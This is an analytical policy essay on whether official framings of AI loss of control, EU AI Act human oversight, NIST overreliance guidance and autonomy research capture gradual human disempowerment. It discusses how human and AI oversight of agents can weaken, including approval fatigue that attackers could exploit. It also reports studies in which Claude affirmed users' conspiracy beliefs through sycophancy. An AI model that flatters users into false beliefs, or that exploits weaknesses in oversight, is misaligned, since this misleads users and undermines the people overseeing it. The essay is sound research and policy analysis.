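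The graph is useful for comparing sudden disasters, and it shows that most of the concrete scenarios fall well short of extinction. Stix and colleagues recognise that economic damage is a limited measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. These would better reflect absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, but people could lose influence while staying healthy and content. Another option is to treat loss of control as a harm in itself, alongside death and financial loss, a view that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* attributes to Gomez. Researchers could then record lost influence without first putting a price on it.

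By Stix and colleagues' definitions, gradual disempowerment arguably belongs in the strict category of loss of control. The boundary of that category is existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Kulveit and colleagues also call the outcome they fear an existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control is potentially a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost.

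Elsewhere they expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important settings with broader permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which AI has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control. This closely resembles the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues, except that here the loss occurs only after a further failure, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. For Kulveit and colleagues, no further failure is needed, because the state of vulnerability may already be a loss of control if institutions no longer need people.

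This difference affects the remedy. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI out of some high-stakes settings and give it only the access and permissions that a task requires. Keeping AI out of those settings would keep some people in their jobs, so it might also slow gradual disempowerment. Limiting permissions probably would not, because an AI that processes tax returns can replace a clerk with no more permissions than the clerk had.

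### Whether incident reporting needs a tight definition

The best argument for a narrow legal definition is that developers need to know which incidents they must report. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the House of Lords Library, the research organisation RAND recommended, in work commissioned by the British government, that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Stix and colleagues add that a vague term encourages people to raise false alarms over minor failures and could make the whole danger look speculative.

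This is a good reason to want a clear definition, but it doesn't explain the ones that legislators have written. Read literally, the EU code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both cover the deleted database, so neither excludes small failures. They leave much less room for cases in which AI follows its instructions. A rule about delegation could be just as clear. For example, a public body might have to report that it had lost control of a service if it could not run it for a week without AI. A drill would test this, and an inspector could check the result. The result would show only whether the body depended on AI, not whether the state still depended on its citizens, but it would be some evidence of a slow process that present rules don't record.

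A law can also require reports when no incident has occurred. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. A legislature could similarly ask for regular figures on delegation, but it would have to get them from employers and public bodies, because a developer seldom knows how many people its customers have replaced. That would require a separate law covering many more organizations, which is perhaps the strongest practical reason to keep SB 53 as it is.

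A narrow definition does little harm if it only determines who must file a form, but official definitions also guide research. Stix and colleagues used four of them to decide which scenarios to study, including one from a regulatory code and one from a bill. If researchers begin with definitions built around misbehaving AI, they will mostly collect evidence about that, and the next official assessment will have little else to summarise. Legislators could reduce this effect by giving the reportable event its own name and keeping "loss of control" for the wider danger.

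### Results on the five-part test

| Question | 2025 Safety Report, passive kind | 2026 Safety Report | EU and US legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Partly: "anyone's control" includes everybody, and the marginalisation of humanity is a possible outcome | Partly, for the same reasons | Mostly fails: the texts are about people who direct a model, such as developers, operators and users |
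| Over what? | Fails: over AI systems | Mostly fails: over AI systems, though the footnote mentions societal functions | Fails: over a model or system |
| By what cause? | Passes: delegation, trust and competition | Partly: broad adoption, but only in a footnote | Mostly fails: misbehaving AI, though the EU wording leaves some room |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the definitions |
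| Can people get it back? | Mostly passes: "no clear path" | Passes: "extremely costly or impossible" | Not stated |

Passive loss of control matches the cause of gradual disempowerment better than either official sense of systemic risk does, because it includes the pressure to delegate. Its most important failure is that it covers only control over AI systems. A government can keep that control completely and still preside over an economy and a state that no longer need most people. The 2026 Singapore Consensus avoids this problem by including the question of how to keep meaningful human control over institutions, but it is a research agenda and doesn't oblige anyone to keep that control.

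## Human oversight: whether checking single decisions preserves collective influence

Human oversight is the official term that comes closest to an enforceable duty to keep people in charge of AI. The AI Act requires it for many uses in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. Unlike the Act's rules on systemic risk, the oversight requirement also puts duties on the organisations that use AI, which is where AI replaces people. It should therefore be the existing rule most likely to stop institutions from learning to do without people.

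### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning whoever develops it or sells it under their own name, must build it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
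- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not include keeping an institution dependent on its staff.

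The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out its main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer otherwise remains free to organise its own resources. Employers must also tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system on staff, but this article does not require the representatives' consent.

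Neither article sets a minimum number of overseers or a minimum time per case. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

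High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI for particular uses, which the law firm DLA Piper lists in *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list does not include company accounts, investment or purchasing, and software that assesses ordinary tax returns does not clearly fit any of the listed uses. A provider can avoid most of the requirements by documenting that its system poses no significant risk of harm.

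None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. Legislators had planned to apply them to the listed uses in August 2026 and to the regulated products a year later. After the changes of July 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. In the amending regulation, the European Union blamed the delay on technical standards and national authorities' preparations running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

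The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installed hiring software in 2026 and left its design alone might therefore never have to follow Article 14. The regulation also softened a general duty on training, so organisations that once had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26.

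### Oversight of AI agents

Article 14 suits a system that makes a recommendation and waits for an answer, but an AI agent may take a long series of actions before anyone looks at the result. In a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanied the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann accept that as these series grow longer, it "becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

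Under their tenth principle, human oversight, people should instead make decisions at defined points, which operators choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can watch the agent as it works, review its actions in batches, or have another AI help check them. A Singaporean government framework they cite gives four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. OpenAI's agent Operator similarly asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it is on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

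The principle includes "graduated autonomy", which lets operators relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This makes sense if the danger is that agents make mistakes, but Kulveit and colleagues worry more about reliable agents, because they give an institution the best reason to stop relying on people. Under graduated autonomy, people decide less as agents improve, and except for high-stakes or irreversible actions, there is no obvious point at which this should stop.

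Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that even if an organisation satisfies all ten principles, an agent may still create risks that spread "through societal systems" to people not involved in its operation. They leave these risks to further research.

### An example with 50 reviewers

A hypothetical benefits office uses AI to decide 200,000 claims a month, and one of its 50 reviewers must sign each decision. Article 14 does not itself require a signature on each case, but EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a cautious office might well want one. If each reviewer works 160 hours a month, they have an average of 2.4 minutes per case.

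Then the number of cases rises tenfold and the office hires nobody, so reviewers have 14.4 seconds for each case. A reviewer still signs every decision and can still override the system or press the stop button.

An inspector might well decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a benefits decision in 14.4 seconds, or that the reviewers lack the necessary support. But the inspector would have to rely on general wording, and the office could reply that it is free to organise its own resources. If the inspector won and the office hired 450 more reviewers, each case would get 2.4 minutes again, and the oversight would be as good as it was at the start.

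Before the office had AI, it needed 625 clerks to decide 200,000 claims a month, assuming each claim took half an hour. Two million claims would have required 6,250 clerks. The office now handles that many with 500 reviewers, 92% fewer people, and still fully satisfies the inspector.

The office could also follow the companion report and concentrate on the cases that matter most. The original 50 reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each of 20,000 difficult claims, and they would probably catch more serious mistakes than by glancing at all two million. But no person would look at the other 99%, and software would probably pick out the difficult claims.

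Oversight duties apply to individual systems or decisions. Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about how many of a society's decisions people still shape, and whether its institutions would struggle without human involvement. An office can follow the oversight rule in every case while the number of decisions people shape falls. This would be true even if its reviewers were excellent, and there is a good deal of evidence that reviewers often aren't.

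### Whether overseers catch what they should

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. The policies rest on the assumption that people can perform the oversight functions assigned to them, but Green concluded from the research available at the time that people cannot. Such policies can then make matters worse by letting vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. In the benefits office, the reviewer who had 14.4 seconds to check and sign a decision is the obvious person to blame if it is wrong.

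*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on human oversight that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they would repay money. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted how well an applicant for a job or a loan would do. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

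Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

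Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this rejection of the AI's advice as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

But the advice changed the overall result. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. This suggests that a veto does not amount to control, because the professionals used theirs freely and their choices as a group still moved towards the AI's recommendations, a shift none of them would have seen in their own 12 decisions.

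In the experiment, the professionals' own preferences also affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one, so the AI added an influence without displacing theirs. It is unclear whether this would last, because each professional made only 12 decisions in an online study, while a reviewer in a real office might make thousands a month for years.

The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Kulveit and colleagues value human officials partly because they can refuse orders. An overseer who always sides with the employer may catch errors but is unlikely to protect people in this way. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common the attitude is, although it would hardly be surprising among employees.

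The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. It called for an integrated system that includes technical measures, organisational changes and clearer rules on when to override an AI. These would probably improve reviewers' work, but they would not affect how many people the organisation needs.

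In a later experiment at the University of Washington, people seem to have followed the AI more readily. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, which the researchers simulated to control the amount of bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions and that one intervention reduced the bias by 13%. In both this experiment and the earlier one, biased advice got past the human who was supposed to catch it.

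Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less incentive to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so they can perform worse with a better algorithm. The paper includes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés for a software engineering job with the help of AI recommendations. A reviewer who finds a mistake every few thousand cases will probably look less carefully than one who finds a mistake every ten, even though an error matters just as much to the person it affects.

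### People supervising agents, and AI supervising AI

Much of the evidence on supervising agents comes from the companies that make them. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic and Perplexity told American officials about "approval fatigue", in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the problem by wearing reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

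Anthropic's February 2026 measurements of its own deployed systems are more encouraging. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. The agents check in with users more often as tasks become more complex. Casper and Mindermann take this as a sign that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

That reading seems fair, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But an interruption shows only that somebody was watching at that moment. Assessing what has happened to human influence also requires knowing how much of the finished work that person shaped, and how many people used to do the work that one person now supervises. Approval and interruption rates don't measure either. In the companion report, Casper and Mindermann call for research on how people use agents after deployment and on how oversight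 shifts, which could include both.

A second AI system supervising the first could examine all two million of the benefits office's cases in full, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. AI developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in their safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may then "struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself", and they want research on how to verify it.

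Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons", so an AI checker can assist the overseers but can't legally replace them. In practice, the difference between assisting and replacing could become rather small. If the AI checker flags 200 cases out of two million and a reviewer looks only at those 200, the reviewer's work depends on one AI's judgement of another. This might well improve safety. But the office staff, who no longer made the decisions, would also have lost much of the checking that the law had seemed to reserve for them.

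### The case for making oversight mandatory

Article 14 aims to protect safety and rights, so a defender of the Act does not have to show that it keeps people needed. But there is a good case that mandatory oversight would do so. A law that requires human overseers creates work that software can't legally take over. Each overseer has a veto, and together they have the more valuable power to stop work. If the law required a person's decision in every case and the 500 reviewers went on strike, the office could not lawfully carry on with AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove this kind of leverage.

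Some reasons to want a person involved also do not depend on accuracy. *Better Together*, an article about human oversight and fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness alongside the absence of bias. A claimant might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate decision from someone who can listen to an explanation and be held responsible for the outcome.

Competition is also a reason to make oversight mandatory, as Kulveit and colleagues propose for critical decisions. If they are right about competition, a firm that voluntarily oversees its AI closely will tend to lose business to one that doesn't. A law would bind both firms, so it could slow the replacement of people across a whole market without putting the more careful firm at a disadvantage.

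Article 14 provides much less of this protection than a law could. Because it sets no minimum amount of oversight, firms can still compete by doing less of it. A bank whose reviewers spend 14 seconds on a loan application has lower costs than one whose reviewers spend ten minutes, and both can claim to comply. Unless regulators enforce the word "effectively" strictly, the careful bank still faces the competitive disadvantage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

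The Act's scope is a bigger weakness. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into delegating decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, which are mostly outside the high-risk list. A European rule also can't do much about a manufacturer abroad that runs its planning and purchasing with AI and exports the goods to Europe. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could oversee AI labour closely even if they tried, because its volume, speed and complexity would be too great.

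Oversight might even speed up the replacement of human decision-makers. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human reviewer increased the uptake of automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. If this holds more widely, having a reviewer makes people more comfortable handing decisions over. In the United States, a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls its logic "intuitive and politically reassuring". A legislature that would hesitate to let software decide benefit claims may agree if a person will check the software's decisions.

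It is hard to say how much this matters. One experiment on uptake does not show that Article 14 will increase automation across the economy, and the cost of reviewers should discourage some firms from automating at all. Whether oversight increases or reduces automation overall probably depends on how much reviewing the rule requires, since cheap oversight would reassure people without slowing automation.

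Legislators could write a stricter law. The two-person rule for biometric matches already sets a number of overseers, and a law could also set a minimum time per case or reserve some decisions entirely for people. But such a law would create a different kind of need from the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government without AI needs clerks to function, whatever its laws require, while a government with AI would need reviewers only because a statute required them, and it could change the statute. The reviewers' leverage would then depend on elections, courts and public opinion, the explicit kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

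A need created by law can still last a long time. Juries exist because the law requires them, since judges could decide the same cases alone. Many countries have kept them for centuries, partly because people see them as a protection against the state, although England has almost abolished them in civil cases. People might come to value mandatory oversight in the same way. The early signs are mixed, as the EU postponed its oversight rules before they applied but did not abandon them.

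Green proposes shifting from human oversight to "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green designed this to prevent harm from government algorithms, not to address displacement, but it puts the question to the public as a whole before adoption, when refusing is still easy. People reviewing a proposal for the benefits office could ask how many people would still be able to decide a claim in ten years, which someone reviewing a single claim is in no position to ask.

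Its main limit is that it covers government agencies but not private firms. It could also produce a long series of approvals, each reasonable on its own, so someone would have to keep track of what they add up to.

### Results on the five-part test

| Question | Article 14 of the AI Act | Companion report's oversight principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Mostly fails: it protects the people whom a system affects and gives powers to its overseers, but does not consider the public as a group | Fails: it concerns the users and operators of an agent |
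| Over what? | Fails: over one system and its output | Fails: over an agent's actions |
| By what cause? | Partly: it applies to AI that works as intended and mentions over-reliance, but not competition | Partly: it recognises that people hand over more as agents improve, but treats this as acceptable if the agent is reliable |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not stated | Not in the principle; the conclusion mentions risks that spread through societal systems and leaves them to future research |
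| Can people get it back? | Partly: overseers can reverse an output or stop the system, but nobody has to check that the institution could manage without it | Partly: irreversible actions need more scrutiny, but the gradual loss of human roles does not |

Human oversight fits the cause of gradual disempowerment better than the legal definitions of loss of control do, because it applies even when no AI has misbehaved. Employers and public bodies also already have oversight duties, so legislators who wanted regular figures on how much decision-making is delegated to AI could add them to those duties instead of writing a separate law.

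## Overreliance and human autonomy: from societies to individual users

Article 14 is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because people who trust a system too readily cannot check it properly. An American standards agency's guidance for organisations and the section on "risks to human autonomy" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both official documents, treat such dependence as a risk for anyone who uses AI. Millions of people already use AI in the ways these documents describe, so researchers can observe the effects directly, but most of their studies look at how individuals respond to a particular system.

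### Overreliance in NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024, six months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. On its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), NIST describes the profile as a way for organisations to identify the risks of generative AI and choose actions that suit "their goals and priorities".

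The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "human-AI configuration", concerns arrangements between a person and an AI system that can lead to automation bias, overreliance, emotional entanglement or treating the system too much like a human. It also includes algorithm aversion, in which people rely on the system too little.

Because the category includes both errors, its standard seems to be whether people's trust matches the system's performance. Suppose a planning office accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations. If only 80% of them are sound, the officials rely on the AI too much. If the vendor improves it until 99% are sound, they arguably rely on it too little. They overrule it 5% of the time in both cases, so overreliance can disappear while people's part in the decisions stays just as small.

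The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised the profile's advice on organisational governance in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). Organisations may need additional human review, more tracking and documentation, and greater management oversight. This is sensible advice for an employer that wants its staff to catch mistakes, but an employer that wants to manage with fewer staff could also follow it, since the guidance leaves organisations to set their own goals.

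### Autonomy in the 2026 Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It has two parts. *Authenticity* means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or deception. *Agency* means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation.

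The word "opportunity" is broad enough to cover gradual disempowerment, because people with good judgement and firm values have less agency if no employer or public body gives them a chance to use either. But the section contains little about institutions. It mentions that AI can influence their decisions about people, and the concern is that the information behind those decisions may be poor.

Section 2.3.2 cites *Gradual Disempowerment* once, under "Evidence gaps", to support the idea that people with weaker decision-making skills might be less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable over time. Bengio and colleagues then cite Kasirzadeh for the broader possibility that disruptions to individual autonomy could "accumulate across interconnected economic, political, and social systems" until they cross a threshold and affect society as a whole.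 They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring them.

The section therefore discusses collective loss for a few sentences, but only as something that begins with harm to individuals. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts less weight on people losing skills than on institutions' declining need for people. Anyone who knew the paper only from this citation would probably think it was about deskilling. Still, a section on individual autonomy is likely to cite the part of a paper that concerns individuals.

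### What the studies found

The first group of studies concerns *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a device or another person. Offloading can free people to think about something else, but they may lose skills they no longer practise.

An observational study at several medical centres found that, three months after doctors began using AI support for colonoscopies, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. Bengio and colleagues do not specify whether this means six percentage points or 6% of the earlier rate. A detection rate of 30% would fall to 24% in the first case and to 28.2% in the second. Other changes during those months might also explain part of the drop. Still, this is probably the most worrying result in the section, because it concerns trained professionals doing their jobs.

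It suggests that a hospital could find it harder to go back to working without AI, but it does not show that doctors have lost any say in how hospitals run. Doctors could detect fewer tumours without AI and still have as much bargaining power as before, as long as hospitals cannot operate without them.

Another study, with 666 participants, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical-thinking behaviour, and that cognitive offloading helped to explain the link. This is weaker evidence of harm, because people were rating themselves and those who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues describe the research as nascent and want more studies. Even if AI does weaken critical thinking, people still have their votes and their labour. They may use that influence badly, which is a different problem from losing it.

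Older research on automation bias found that people doing aviation and monitoring tasks sometimes missed problems that an automated system failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice when it was wrong. In a more recent randomised experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct these errors if doing so took extra effort, or if they had more favourable attitudes toward AI.

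The finding about effort matters in workplaces because employers usually decide how much effort a correction takes. If an employee can agree with the AI in one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, the employer has made agreement more likely. The experiment cannot show whether the employer would still need that employee in five years.

In a study with more direct implications for public life, participants wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved toward those the chatbot suggested. Unlike a doctor's loss of skill, this effect could push many people in the same direction if they all used the same model.

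Use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, has grown rapidly, and some companions have tens of millions of users. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and one longitudinal randomised study found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. The associations with heavy use are hard to interpret because lonely people have more reason to seek a companion. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

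OpenAI data suggest that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, as Bengio and colleagues' other estimates imply.

Kulveit and colleagues also discuss companions, but they focus less on loneliness. They imagine AI filling the roles of coworkers, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. They call this "not obviously bad in and of itself", but say it would leave people much less able to steer how culture develops. By the standards of most of these studies, a companion that cured loneliness would be a success, but it might also attract more users and so speed up the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

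The proposed remedies are mostly aimed at users too. They include teaching people to use AI well, holding them more accountable for their decisions, and running "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether employees depend on AI too much. Bengio and colleagues note that people often delegate work for convenience, so making them do it themselves would remove some of the benefit. They also warn policymakers that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy AI before its effects can be carefully evaluated. This is the closest the section comes to the competitive pressure described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the danger here is rushed evaluation.

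### Two meanings of "human influence"

"Human Influence" is one of six areas of risk in *Our Research Agenda*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's research programme in this area studies how AI might manipulate, persuade, deceive or imperceptibly influence people. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term "human influence" in their work on gradual disempowerment, but they mean the influence that people have over the economy, culture and the state.

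The institute mainly runs laboratory studies that measure effects on individuals, covering deliberate persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with AI, and subtle manipulation for commercial or political ends. In one study, a "detective" chats with another player, who has been told to be either honest or deceptive, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can play either role. The game measures how well the chatbot can deceive people and read their intentions, but it was not designed to measure whether a government still depends on its citizens.

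The two subjects overlap. The institute expects people to delegate more decisions to AI and warns that large-scale manipulation could destabilise society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing how well AI can influence people emotionally, as one measure of its power over culture. The programme could therefore provide evidence about one cause of gradual disempowerment, but AI could also take over a department's work without persuading anyone.

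### Measuring disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The most direct attempt to measure disempowerment among users, *Who's in Charge?*, appeared in January 2026. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

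In the researchers' terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for this, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody really values. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the transcripts. One model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

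Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common of the three kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

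The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people may not notice the harm or never return to mention it.

The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on society and culture and less than 1% on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

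In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, and the rise may partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models only to please users might encourage disempowerment. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering responses. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of such responses.

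This is useful evidence about users, and it uses a clearer definition than much of the research on overreliance. The definition separates disempowerment from loss of skill. Someone who navigates by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill, but the researchers do not consider that person less empowered. The colonoscopy result could still count as disempowerment, because a doctor who misses a tumour has an inaccurate view of the patient.

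The method has a serious limitation as a measure of collective influence. Suppose a programmer uses Claude to automate an insurer's claims department. The programmer understands the task, wants to do it and is pleased with the result. The first model would probably discard the conversation as technical, and if it did not, the second would be unlikely to rate it as disempowering. The claims staff, who took no part in the conversation, would be the people most affected.

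### Whether dependent individuals add up to a disempowered public

The argument connecting the two levels is that if AI weakens the judgement of many individuals, the public they make up will have less influence over the systems it lives under. This is plausible, but the evidence does not cover several of its steps.

*Who's in Charge?* counts conversations and does not follow people from one to the next, so it does not measure persistence. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would have severe potential to distort reality. Those could come from many people who each have one such conversation or from far fewer who have them constantly, and only the second group is clearly dependent.

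The dependence also has to affect something people use to steer society, such as a trade union or an election. Letting an AI write one's romantic messages may be sad, but it does not obviously weaken either of these.

The effect of individual errors on a collective decision also depends on whether they cancel out. The researchers describe a person who asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment fails to express the person's real view. Suppose 10,000 residents comment, 5,200 against the plan and 4,800 for it. If AI reverses a random 10% of the comments on each side, the count becomes 5,160 against and 4,840 for, and the opponents still win. If it reverses only 10% of the opponents' comments, it makes about half as many errors, but all in the same direction, so the count becomes 4,680 against and 5,320 for, and the opponents lose.

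The evidence does not settle which case is more realistic. The writing study suggests that a widely used model could push people in the same direction. But in the Claude conversations, the most common way of distorting reality was sycophancy, where the AI agreed with whatever the user already believed. Sycophancy would tend to push people in different directions, which might do another kind of harm by making the public more divided and less able to act together.

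The largest gap concerns institutions. Politicians still need the votes of people who reason badly, and factories still need workers who consult chatbots about everyday choices. The public loses influence only if institutions need people less or can ignore them more easily. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one possible link, competition from human-AI teams whose work departs from human values, but does not test it empirically.

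The argument is stronger for a small number of people in important jobs. If the few hundred engineers who could run a power grid without AI lost that ability, the country would lose the option of switching the AI off, however well everyone else could think. Bengio and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for a similar claim, and the colonoscopy study gives it some support. But the risk depends much more on who loses a skill than on how many people do, so an average across all users could easily miss it.

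People can also lose collective influence even when nobody relies too much on AI. In a hypothetical port city, 6,000 people load ships and handle the paperwork. They can close the port by going on strike, so the company that runs it negotiates with them and the city council pays attention to what they want. The company then automates most of the work with AI. The system is accurate, and the 300 people who remain check it carefully and can stop it. The other 5,700 leave with good pensions. They think as clearly as before, see their friends and never use a chatbot.

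Researchers who repeated the studies of automation bias and AI companions in this city would find nothing alarming. The former workers are fully empowered by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, because they understand their situation and live by their own values. But they can no longer close the port, so the company and the council have less reason to listen to them.

Automating one port would not by itself amount to gradual disempowerment. The former workers can still vote, and when shipping containers put many dockworkers out of work in the twentieth century, other employers still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could reduce most employers' need for people, and the state's as well. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could occur "either with or without" significant situational disempowerment.

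Dependence can also result from collective loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI handles more of culture and social life, people who avoid it will find it harder to take part. Eventually people might need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. Someone in that position would depend on AI completely, but it would be odd to call this overreliance if the AI worked well and there was no alternative, and a course on using AI wisely would not help them much.

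Researchers would have to measure institutions as well as users to detect this kind of loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Nobody has shown that these figures would track public influence accurately. But they could reveal a change like the one in the port city, and could be a starting point for the methods that Bengio and colleagues say are lacking.

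### Results on the five-part test

| Question | Overreliance in the NIST profile | Human autonomy in the 2026 Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Fails: the risk concerns people who interact with an AI system | Mostly fails: the evidence is about individuals, with a few sentences on society |
| Over what? | Fails: over their own use of the system | Mostly fails: over their own beliefs and choices, though institutional accountability appears once |
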